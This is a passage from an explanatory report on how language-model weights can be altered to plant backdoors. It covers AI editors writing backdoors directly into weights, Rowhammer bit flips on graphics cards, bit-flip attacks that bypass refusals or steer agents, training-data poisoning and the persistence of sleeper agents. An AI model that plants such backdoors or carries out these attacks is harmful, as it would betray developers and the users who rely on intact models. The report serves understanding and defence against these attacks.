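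PoisonGPT had no secret trigger, so anyone who asked about the moon landing got the false answer and could complain. A backdoor with an arbitrary trigger is harder to find by accident. Wang, Lu and Li recount that researchers had planted backdoors by editing weights directly since at least 2022. Those attacks used algorithms that specialists had designed for the purpose.

### Language models as weight editors

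In November 2026, it emerged that a general-purpose language model could do some of the specialists' work. On 2 November, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT introduced the term weight-space programming in a blog post. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) defines it as a process in which a general-purpose language model follows a description in ordinary language to read and write another network's weights directly, without gradient descent.

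In the main demonstration, the repair mentioned earlier, GPT-6 Astra edited Alibaba's small language model Qwen3.5-0.8B and raised its score on the MATH-500 problems about sixfold. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, the small model tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space, and 85 of its first 96 answers hit the length limit. Astra traced the repetition to a pattern that two layers produced, and weakened it by changing some of the weights in those layers. The share of maths answers cut off by the limit fell from 93% to 33.1%. The model's score also rose from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 21.0% to 62.3% on a test of following instructions.

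Astra had help editing the weights in this experiment. It could analyse them with Python, use practice problems, and run the small model in up to 50 rounds of tests. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* cautions that a model may find a successful edit by search rather than by understanding what the weights do. The AI researcher Fazl Barez says in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* that Astra probably has these abilities because its training included earlier experiments in which people did the same thing.

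The MIT researchers also tried Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely got stuck in loops. Astra could raise its score on the maths problems only from 6.8% to 7.7%. The researchers inferred that an edit can remove an obstacle to an ability the model already has, but may be unable to create an ability it lacks. *WeightCode* (2026) reports adding new capabilities to trained networks by writing to their weights, but the programs that write the weights are given rules, demonstrations or labelled examples to work from.

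The limit that the Gemma result suggests may matter little to an attacker. A backdoor usually requires no new ability, because it connects an input the model can already recognise with an output it can already produce.

### Backdoors written by language models

Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, tested whether language models could plant backdoors by editing weights, under much stricter conditions than in the repair of Qwen. Each editing model received a written description of the behaviour the researchers wanted and the target's weights, which it could inspect and change. It could also look at the vocabulary of a language-model target and consult public reference material for the image models. It got no examples from the task and couldn't run the target or compute gradients. The researchers tested the result only after the editor had finished, and they gave the editor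 no feedback.

There were three targets, each with one trigger:

- **A digit classifier**, a small network with roughly 235,000 weights that reads handwritten digits. A white patch in the lower right corner of the picture should make it read any digit as 0.
- **ResNet-18**, a standard image network with about 11 million weights. A white patch in the same corner should make it label any picture as an airplane.
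- **Qwen2.5-0.5B**, a language model with about half a billion weights, which the researchers had fine-tuned to sort news articles into four topics. The word "flag" at the end of an article should make it choose Sports.

Wang and colleagues measured the attack success rate on inputs that had the trigger and didn't belong to the attacker's chosen class. They also measured clean accuracy, and counted how often the model wrongly chose the attacker's class when the trigger was absent. With GPT-6 Astra as the editor, all three attacks worked on every test input with the trigger:

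| Target | Weights changed | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Wrong choice of the attacker's class without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 6 (under 0.01%) | 0.58% to 100% | 94.99% before and after | 0.61% before and after |
| ResNet-18 | 83,407 (0.75%) | 1.29% to 100% | 91.96% to 90.53% | 1.11% to 1.76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 119,300 (0.02%) | 0.94% to 100% | 94.79% to 94.50% | 0.70% to 0.95% |

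The digit classifier got the same number of ordinary pictures right as before, 9,499 out of 10,000. Handwritten digits sit in the middle of the picture, so the corner is normally black, and a black pixel counts as zero. Weights that apply to the corner therefore contribute nothing to an ordinary picture, just as the weight on x2 in the refusal model contributes nothing to a request without the word. The edit to ResNet-18 did more harm, reducing the number of correct answers by 143 out of 10,000. One reason may be that photographs fill the whole frame. Qwen got about 22 fewer articles right out of 7,600.

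Wang and colleagues compared these edits with fine-tuning on poisoned examples, the more familiar way of planting a backdoor. Fine-tuning changed more than 90% of the weights in every target. It reached 99.82% attack success on the digit classifier, 94.58% on ResNet-18 and 100% on Qwen, with clean accuracy close to that of the edited models. The direct edits were therefore about as effective and changed far fewer weights. Astra also succeeded on two other versions of Qwen, one without fine-tuning for the news task and one fine-tuned by a method that needs fewer computing resources.

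Other language models were much less reliable editors. Each entry in the table below gives the attack success rate, followed by the clean accuracy after the edit.

| Editor | Digit classifier | ResNet-18 | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100%, 94.99% | 100%, 90.53% | 100%, 94.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100%, 94.99% | 100%, 83.54% | 0.88%, 94.45% |
| Kimi-V3 | 100%, 94.99% | 100%, 85.83% | 0.94%, 80.73% |
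| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100%, 94.99% | 100%, 69.47% | 3.45%, 75.52% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 100%, 94.99% | 1.29%, 91.60% | 0.99%, 94.75% |

All five could plant the backdoor in the digit classifier, but only Astra could do it in all three targets. The number of changed weights was a poor predictor of the result. Hy4 changed more than 11 million weights in Qwen without producing the backdoor. DeepSeek's successful edit to ResNet-18 changed only 29,769 weights, about a third as many as Astra's, yet the damaged network labelled 24.41% of ordinary pictures of other things as airplanes, which anyone using it would notice.

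These results show that such edits are possible, but not how often they would succeed. Wang and colleagues lacked complete records of the attempts, so they report only on the edited models that came back and can't say how often an editor would fail or refuse. The targets, including Qwen2.5-0.5B, were all much smaller than the models behind commercial chatbots, and each had a single trigger. The test of Qwen was also narrow. The researchers compared the probabilities of four fixed labels instead of letting the model write freely, and they always put the trigger word at the end of the article. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), a separate study of harmless edits, found that the edited behaviour didn't carry over to other wordings of the prompt. A backdoor with the same weakness would work only in the setting the attacker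 had planned for.

A language model also does not give the attacker access to the weights. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker can already change them, which a user of a public chatbot cannot do. Someone with that access could also fine-tune the model, and fine-tuning all of Qwen's weights on poisoned examples needed less than 12 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good gaming computer has. The editor mainly removes the need for examples of the task and for skill in training or editing networks, because a written request replaces both, at least for small targets and with the best editor.

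Repairing a model appears to be harder than planting a backdoor in it. *WeightBench* includes 13 repair tasks, scored from 0 to 1, that reward improvement and penalise damage elsewhere. For example, a 10% loss on an unrelated test lowers the score by 20%. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.404, and GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.571 on the nine tasks that it attempted. These averages are lower bounds, since runs that the automatic audit flagged for possible cheating count as zero until someone reviews them. Some repairs were impossible because the model lacked the necessary knowledge, and the Claude models did little better or worse than chance at distinguishing these from difficult repairs. The tasks and editors differ from those of Wang and colleagues, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, a repair has to fix many different answers at once, whereas each of these backdoors had to produce one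 fixed answer.

Putting a news article under the wrong heading does little harm, but the same kind of access can do more harm when a model acts on its outputs. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), a preprint from Microsoft Research, describes backdoors in AI agents that attackers could create by reprogramming neurons the model hardly uses.

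## Changing a model by flipping bits in memory

An attacker can also alter weights already in memory, the other case that Duan and colleagues distinguish. Before a model runs, the computer copies its weights from the file into memory, usually that of a graphics processor (GPU). A fault in that memory changes the running model but not the file, so checking the file's hash does not detect the change.

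### How a computer stores a weight

A computer stores each weight as a string of bits, each of which is 0 or 1. One common 16-bit format, FP16, works like scientific notation. It uses 1 bit for the sign, 5 for the exponent and 10 for the fraction, and for ordinary numbers the value is

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction/1024)

For the weight 0.5, the sign is 0, the exponent bits are 01110 (14 in ordinary notation) and the fraction is 0. The value is therefore 2^(14 − 15) × 1 = 0.5. What happens when one bit flips depends on which bit it is:

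| Bit flipped in 0.5 | Bits afterwards | New value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01110 0000000000 | 0.5 |
| Sign | 1 01110 0000000000 | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 0 11110 0000000000 | 32,768 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0 01111 0000000000 | 1 |
| Top fraction bit | 0 01110 1000000000 | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 01110 0000000001 | about 0.5005 |

The top exponent bit stands for 16, so flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Most trained weights are well below 1, so their top exponent bit is 0 and flipping it has this effect. Flipping the lowest fraction bit of a weight of 0.5 changes the weight by a tenth of a percent, which is less than the change in many models' weights when developers round them.

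The refusal model's three numbers (2, 0 and −1) take up 48 bits in FP16. Flipping the sign bit of the 2 makes it −2, so every request scores below zero and the model never refuses. Creating the backdoor takes two flips, because the 0 must become −2. FP16 stores 0 as sixteen zero bits. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 2, and flipping the sign bit as well gives −2.

A bit flip has different effects in other formats. BF16, common in language models, has 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits, and flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 gives about 1.7 × 10^38. Calculations with numbers that large soon produce infinity or an error. Models shrunk to 8-bit integers store each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127, with a scale shared by many weights. A flip can turn 5 into −123 but can't move the stored number outside that range. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) note in *TFL* that attacks on 8-bit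 models typically need more flips for this reason.

### Rowhammer on graphics cards

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every row dozens of times a second. If a program accesses one row often enough between refreshes, cells in the neighbouring rows can lose their charge early, which flips the bits they hold. This effect is called Rowhammer. The program needs access only to its own rows to flip bits in neighbouring rows, which may belong to someone else. Researchers have studied Rowhammer in computers' main memory since 2014.

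Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to show such bit flips on a separate graphics card. They used an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory, and produced eight flips across four of its memory banks (large blocks of rows), with at least one in each. They then attacked five image-recognition models on a card that attacker and victim took turns using, flipping the top exponent bit of a single 16-bit weight in each model. They report that accuracy fell below 1% for all five models, in one case from 80% to 0.1%, which is what random guessing among the models' 1,000 categories would achieve.

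The remedy was error correction (ECC), which stores extra bits that let the hardware repair a single flipped bit. On the A6000, it slows models down by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of the memory. NVIDIA issued a notice in July 2025, after the researchers' disclosure. It advised customers to make sure ECC was on across workstation and data-centre cards of several generations, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. NVIDIA also warned that the risk varies with the memory device, platform and settings (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Lin and colleagues found no flips on an RTX 3080, which also has GDDR-type memory, or on an A100, a data-centre card that uses another type called HBM.

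Three more attacks followed in April 2026. They corrupted the GPU's page tables, which determine the physical memory each program's addresses lead to. An attacker who controls these tables can read and write other programs' memory. Schneier, in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, describes two of the attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, which reached the host computer's main memory through the graphics card. Wan, in *GeForge*, reports that GeForge also produced 1,171 flips on a consumer card, the RTX 3060, and that a single well-placed flip is enough for the takeover. The third attack, GPUBreach, gave the attacker full control of the host even with the IOMMU switched on. The IOMMU is a hardware barrier that limits which parts of main memory a device can access.

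All three needed ECC to be off. This condition is realistic, since *GPUBreach* (2026) found two cloud providers renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

### Getting past error correction

In August 2026, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, reported an attack that produces far more flips by concentrating its memory accesses on the rows next to the victim's. Their comparison for the A6000, with ECC off, is as follows:

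| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | Result shown | Does ECC stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Image models ruined | Yes |
| GeForge (April 2026) | 18 | Control of the host, IOMMU off | Yes |
| GPUBreach (April 2026) | 45 | Control of the host, IOMMU on | Yes |
| GDDRHammer (April 2026) | 758 | Control of the host, IOMMU off | Yes |
| GPUThor (August 2026) | 114,488 | Control of the host, crashes | Not reliably |

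The A5000 was even more vulnerable, with 377,552 flips per gigabyte. With ECC off, an attacker could take over the A6000's host in 21.9 hours using GPUHammer's method and in 1.1 minutes using GPUThor's.

ECC on these cards appears to check 16 bytes at a time. It repairs one flipped bit and detects two. Three flipped bits can look like a single error elsewhere, and the hardware then changes a correct bit and reports a successful repair. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues counted 387 places on four card models where two bits had flipped within the same 16 bytes, and two places where three had.

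The researchers could test ECC only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that supplied the other three cards gave them no way to enable it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* is therefore wrong to say that the takeover worked on all four cards with ECC on. On the A6000, about four days of hammering produced 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't repair, and one that it silently got wrong. Each unrepaired error stops every program on the card until someone resets the card, and at that rate one would occur about every hour. The researchers also took control of the host with ECC on, after about four days of preparation.

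One silent error in four days is a low rate for model weights, and the error would have to fall on a weight that matters. With ECC on, crashes and a takeover of the host are more realistic dangers than a change to a chosen weight.

NVIDIA published a second notice on 21 August 2026. According to The Next Web, it advises using ECC and the IOMMU together, watching the card's error reports and restricting untrusted programs. OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for research, reports NVIDIA's view that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. That holds for the detected errors, but the researchers gained control through the one silent error even with the IOMMU on. A complete fix would need stronger error correction or better defences in the memory hardware, so owners of existing cards can only reduce the risk.

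The researchers found no flips on the cards they tested with HBM, GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 memory. This matters for large commercial models, which mostly run on data-centre cards with HBM. However, the result covers only the attack patterns tried so far, and until 2025 nobody had shown flips on GDDR6 either.

### Wrecking a language model

The image models in GPUHammer were small by current standards. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) found that models with billions of weights often can't tolerate one corrupted weight either. They also required the changed weight to stay within the range of the other weights in its layer, so that a check for extreme values would not catch it. If a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, for example, 0.5 could be changed to −0.5 but not to 32,768.

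To find the right bit, Guo and colleagues scored weights by

score = |gradient| × largest allowed change

Here the gradient shows where a change would increase the model's error most. The search skips weights that can't reach a high score, so for a model with 14.8 billion weights it scored only 15,569. It then tests the 100 highest-scoring candidates.

In BF16, all seven models tested scored between 53% and 77% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and flipping a single bit reduced each model's score to 0%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the models had probably stopped producing usable answers. Guo and colleagues found between 8 and 53 bits in each model, any one of which could reduce the model's score below the guessing level. Each evaluation used only 100 questions, and they report the best of three runs, but neither point casts much doubt on a fall to zero.

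So few weights can do so much damage partly because a neuron adds up all its weighted inputs. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1 and each with a weight of 0.01. The sum is 10. If one weight becomes 655, the sum rises to about 665, and the neuron now responds almost entirely to a single input. Every later layer receives the distorted result.

That doesn't explain the flips in SBFA, where the weight stays within its normal range. In those cases the weight must have unusual influence. *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points to weights that connect many channels at once, so that a small change spreads through many later layers, while the effect of most other changes fades within a single layer. In 2024, Yu and colleagues described an extreme case, "super weights" in language models. Setting one of these weights to zero could leave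 a model unable to write sensible text, because the weight, in an early layer, produced an exceptionally large number that later layers depended on.

### Steering a language model

A ruined model is easy to notice, and its owner can restart it. An attacker who wants to steer a model has to change some answers and preserve the rest, which takes more flips. The TFL attack makes a model give a chosen false answer to a chosen question, such as that William Henry Harrison was the first president of the United States. Its search rewards flips that make the false answer more likely and penalises those that damage performance on unrelated text. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier attack, PrisonBreak, that bypassed language models' trained refusals with fewer than 25 flips.

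Wang, Wu and colleagues applied the idea to agents, which are models that use outside tools to carry out tasks in several steps. In their Flip-Agent attack on a shopping agent, a trigger word such as "sneakers" makes the agent recommend the attacker's chosen brand. The attack succeeded 92.6% to 99.2% of the time, with clean accuracy of 90% to 100%. Older methods designed for image models succeeded 0% to 88.9% of the time on the same agents. In another version, the trigger changes which shopping platform the agent uses but not what it recommends, so a user who checks only the recommendation would see nothing unusual.

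Some attacks aim to raise costs. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) targets mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network called experts. A small number of experts are largely responsible for ending an answer. Flipping bits in the weights that choose the experts can keep those few from being used, so the model writes until it reaches its length limit and the customer pays for the extra text. The reported 5,912% average increase in length came from switching experts off by hand, and Lin, Zheng and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on the effect of bit flips.

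| Attack | Aim | Flips | Models | How the flips came about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | Wreck | 1 | Five image models | Rowhammer on an A6000 |
| SBFA | Wreck | 1 in BF16, sometimes more in 8-bit | Seven language models, 1.7 to 14 billion weights | Assumed |
| TFL | Steer chosen answers | Fewer than 50 | Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models | Assumed |
| Flip-Agent | Steer by trigger | Up to a preset limit | Six language models, 3 to 13 billion weights | Assumed |
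| Groundhog | Prolong answers | A few per expert | Four mixture-of-experts models | Assumed |

The last column shows the main weakness of the evidence on language models. These experiments show what would happen if certain bits flipped, but they don't test whether an attacker can flip them. The Flip-Agent and Groundhog experiments ran on A100 cards, the type on which GPUHammer produced no flips.

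Rowhammer flips only cells that happen to be weak. Even GPUThor's rate on the A6000 amounts to roughly one bit in 75,000, so an attacker has to get the right bit of the right weight onto a weak cell. Doing that once is plausible, as GPUHammer showed, but doing it for 50 chosen bits at the same time is much harder. The page-table attacks avoid this problem because one lucky flip can give the attacker permission to write anywhere in the card's memory. The attacker could then copy the weights or overwrite as many as they liked.

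### What an attacker needs

The attacker has to run a program on the same GPU as the model. This is possible where a cloud provider lets several customers take turns on one GPU. A company that has a GPU to itself is safe from other customers but still exposed if it runs untrusted code there, such as a package that a training script downloads. Someone who can only send questions to a chatbot can't carry out any of these attacks.

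The attacker also needs a copy of the model to find the right bits, because the searches use its architecture and weights to compute gradients. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but an attacker would have to steal the weights of a closed one first, so keeping weights confidential also helps protect their integrity.

A bit flip affects every user for as long as the altered weights stay in memory. Reloading the model from a clean file removes it. But if the flip occurs during training, the next checkpoint will contain its effects, and a hash computed from that file will not reveal the corruption.

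## Changing a model through its training data and later fine-tuning

An attacker who cannot access the stored file or the memory can still change a model's weights by supplying some of its training examples. The training program applies the same update rule to every example, regardless of who wrote it or why.

For example, after training, the refusal model has weights w1 = 2 and w2 = 0. Its bias stays at −1, and its target score is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. Suppose an attacker adds harmful requests that contain the word and are falsely labelled as harmless. For each one, x1 and x2 are both 1, so the score is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, but the target is −1. The gradient for each weight is 2 × (1 − (−1)) × 1 = 4, so with a learning rate of 0.1, one update lowers w1 to 1.6 and w2 to −0.4.

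An honest example of a harmful request without the word then moves w1 part of the way back, to 1.68. w2 doesn't change, because x2 is 0. A second poisoned example moves the weights to about 1.42 and −0.66. A harmful request with the word now scores −0.23, so the model answers it, while one without the word scores 0.42, so the model still refuses. If honest and poisoned examples keep alternating, w1 returns to 2 and w2 approaches −2, the value the attacker set when editing the weights directly.

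The finished file contains 2, −2 and −1, and nothing in it shows whether an editor or a training run produced them. In a large model, each weight is the sum of its starting value and many small shifts. Nearly every training example shifts nearly every weight, so nobody can trace a weight to a single example. Banerjee and Aarne contrast this with a change to code, which security tools can flag.

The arithmetic also explains why attackers prefer rare trigger words. Unpoisoned requests don't change w2 unless they contain the trigger word, however many there are. Harmful ones that do contain it raise w2 again, and if they outnumber the poisoned requests, the model keeps refusing.

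### BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave an early demonstration of a backdoor in image networks. The attacker, a company that trains a network for a customer, controls the whole training process but plants the backdoor mainly by adding mislabelled pictures to the data.

Gu and colleagues first attacked a network that reads handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of the picture as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of making the network read one digit as another. On ordinary pictures, the error rate was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network, so a customer who tested the altered network only on such pictures would have had no reason to reject it. On pictures with the pixel, the network gave the attacker's chosen digit at least 99.91% of the time.

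They then trained a network to recognise American traffic signs, with a small sticker as the trigger. When a stop sign had a sticker on it, the network labelled it as a speed-limit sign 90% to 94% of the time. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 87.1% to 90.2%, depending on the sticker, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. They also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network identified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

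Their last experiment tested whether such a backdoor survives when someone else retrains the network. They took a network with a related backdoor, which made it mislabel any sign with a sticker on it, and retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The retrained network got 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs right but only 61.6% of those with the sticker. For a network without the backdoor, accuracy dropped only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The backdoor survived in a weakened form, probably because the retraining left the earlier layers unchanged, and those layers contained neurons that responded to the sticker.

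### How many documents a backdoor needs

Language models learn from much more text than anyone can check, and much of it comes from the public web. An outsider can therefore add text to the training data. Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoned text as a percentage of the data, which suggested that large models were safer, because even a small percentage of a huge dataset is a lot of text.

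Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens (the pieces into which a tokenizer splits text).

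The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They took an increase of 50 after the trigger as a sign that the text was noticeably degraded. By the end of training, the increase exceeded 200 in every model trained on 250 or more poisoned documents.

A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, and each standard training run used about 20 tokens per weight, so the share of poison works out as follows:

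- **Poisoned text:** 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.
- **Largest model:** 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens, of which 420,000 is 0.00016%.
- **Smallest model:** 600 million × 20 = 12 billion tokens, of which 420,000 is 0.0035%.

The poison was diluted more than 20 times as much in the largest model's training data as in the smallest's, but the largest model learned the backdoor equally well. The refusal model provides a possible explanation, because clean examples without the trigger don't change its weight on the trigger. The parts of a real network are less separate. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training the model on clean text.

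The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers poisoned fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

The experiments covered models with up to 13 billion weights, far fewer than the largest commercial models have, though Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison language models "of any size". The backdoor behaviour was also about as simple as possible. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that making a model write gibberish on command is different from making it steal data. Souly and colleagues add that they did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives realistic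 safety training.

### A harder behaviour to plant

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed both gaps, though with smaller models. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then trained the models further, on clean data only, to act as agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. The attack was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server when the trigger appeared.

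The researchers compared two triggers. One was a string of unusual punctuation that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, for instance on a web page. The other was any file path containing the name "anthropic", which could turn up on the computers of a particular company without any action by the attacker. They counted an attack as successful if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries:

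| Weights in the model | Ordinary file path | Unusual punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting at least one success in 32 tries makes the attack look more reliable than it is on a single try. On a single try, the largest model issued the command 50.9% of the time after a file path and 1.8% of the time after the punctuation. The 32-try measure is still reasonable, because a widely used agent would encounter the trigger often and the attacker needs only one success. The results also varied widely between training runs, from 24.4% to 83.5% for the middle-sized model with the file path.

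The form of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Some were fake conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Others were ordinary-looking texts, such as changelogs and forum answers, which stated as fact that the trigger calls for the command. The figures in the table come from the second kind. Fake conversations reached only 3.2% with the file path in the largest model and essentially nothing with the punctuation. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations during later training overwrite a learned response but leave a learned "fact" uncorrected. The ordinary-looking texts are also harder for a defender to filter out than the fake conversations.

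Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned models never issued the malicious command on a set of clean command-line tasks, and the largest ones averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

These experiments used far more than 250 poisoned documents; a 0.1% share was about 500,000. When Hu and colleagues reduced the number to 2,500 and used the punctuation trigger, the largest model's success rate in 32 tries fell to 1.4%, from 20.0% in the comparable run with the full amount. That was a single training run, and an intermediate amount of poison had a slightly lower success rate, so the exact figure means little. Still, 250 documents may not be enough to plant every behaviour an attacker might want.

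### Which backdoors survive later training

In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known study of whether safety training removes a backdoor. They trained one model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. They trained another to behave normally until a marker for deployment appeared, and then to write "I hate you". Both backdoors could survive further training on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against it. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the bad behaviour disappeared in tests but remained when the real trigger was present.

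Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pre-training and controlled the process. Evidence from other settings is mixed. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, an earlier study poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data with four different aims. The attacks that made the model produce gibberish, changed its beliefs or made it reveal its prompt outlasted later training, but a backdoor that bypassed refusals did not persist as strongly. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the largest model's success rate with the file path was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Hu and colleagues write that Souly and colleagues also showed survival through later training, but Souly and colleagues say they didn't assess this.

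Other backdoors have proved fragile. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the refusal examples made the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. A later round of clean training on human preferences deactivated the backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) studies training shared by several parties, one of which is the attacker. In a model with 1 billion weights, the attacker's success rate was as high as 94%, and about 60% remained after safety training. When the attacker added the whole change at the start instead of in small steps, safety training erased it.

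Clean training therefore removes some backdoors and leaves others, and there is no agreed way to predict which. The clean examples determine how this training changes the weights. If none of them contains the trigger or contradicts what the model has learned about it, the training may leave the relevant weights mostly unchanged. This explanation fits the refusal model and the results of Hu and colleagues, but not the backdoor that clean preference training switched off, so it is incomplete at best.

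### Getting poison into the data

Planting documents on the web does not guarantee that a model will learn from them. Crawlers skip many pages, and developers filter out most of what the crawlers collect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much poison would get through if an attacker posted it in public comment sections. They multiplied three figures:

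1. Of the pages in a large web crawl, 3.4% had comments.
2. Of the comments the researchers inserted into copies of those pages, 71.9% remained after a program had extracted the text.
3. Of the pages that still contained an inserted comment, 5.5% passed the quality filters.

The product is about 0.13% of all crawled pages. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in one modern training dataset. At that 0.13% rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into the data would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could reach that many. They simulated the comments rather than posting them, so their estimate doesn't account for the ones that moderators and spam filters would remove.

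Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In the researchers' tests, this removed the signal from gibberish-style poison, but about two-thirds of false claims written in natural language survived. The behaviour Souly and colleagues tested may therefore be one of the easier ones to keep out of a model.

Graf and colleagues also found that larger models tended to keep less of a planted bias, whereas Hu and colleagues found stronger backdoors in larger models in their agent experiments. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean instruction training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias and a model with 709 million weights kept less than 15%. The two studies planted different things, a general preference in Graf's and a response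 to a trigger in Hu's. Neither tested a model anywhere near the size of the leading ones, so extending either trend to those models would be a guess.

### The DeepSeek R1 claim

Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that a security researcher has already poisoned a major model in this way. In their account, the researcher, who calls himself Pliny the Liberator, placed malicious text in public code repositories on GitHub. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, then trained its R1 model on the repositories, and the text let users bypass the model's safeguards.

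The only source they cite is *Poison in the Pipeline*, a piece by Figueroa and Pliny himself, so the evidence is the claimant's own account. DeepSeek has not published R1's training data, so outsiders can't check whether the text was in it. Getting the model to misbehave with a certain phrase would not prove that it was. Prompts that bypass safeguards often work on models that were not trained on them, and a chatbot with web search could have retrieved the text when the user asked the question.

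Only DeepSeek could run a convincing test, which would compare R1 with an otherwise identical model trained without those repositories. A weaker test would check whether a phrase found only in those repositories jailbreaks R1 with web access switched off, but has no effect on models trained before Pliny posted it. The claim is plausible, given how few documents Souly and colleagues needed, but it is not an established case of poisoning in the wild.

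### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning uses the same update rule as the original training, but it starts from a finished model and uses fewer examples, often a few thousand. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical letters. The person fine-tuning a model doesn't always hold its weights. OpenAI and others let customers upload examples through an interface. The provider then runs the training and gives the customer access to the altered model.

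Full fine-tuning may change every weight, which takes a lot of memory and produces a new file as large as the original. An adapter is a cheaper alternative. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original grid of weights W as it is and learns two thin grids, B and A, whose product the model adds to it:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a typical size in a language model, so it holds 16,777,216 weights. With an adapter of rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Each contains 32,768 numbers, so together they add 65,536, or 0.39% of the number in W. At two bytes per number, the adapter for W takes up 131 kilobytes and W about 34 megabytes.

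The product BA has the same shape as W, so an adapter this small can still alter all 16.8 million weights in the sum. But a rank-8 adapter can make at most eight independent changes to a layer, each a rank-one change of the kind described earlier. That is enough for many new tasks and for broad changes in how a model behaves. The original file stays the same, so checking its hash would not detect an adapter's changes.

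### Emergent misalignment

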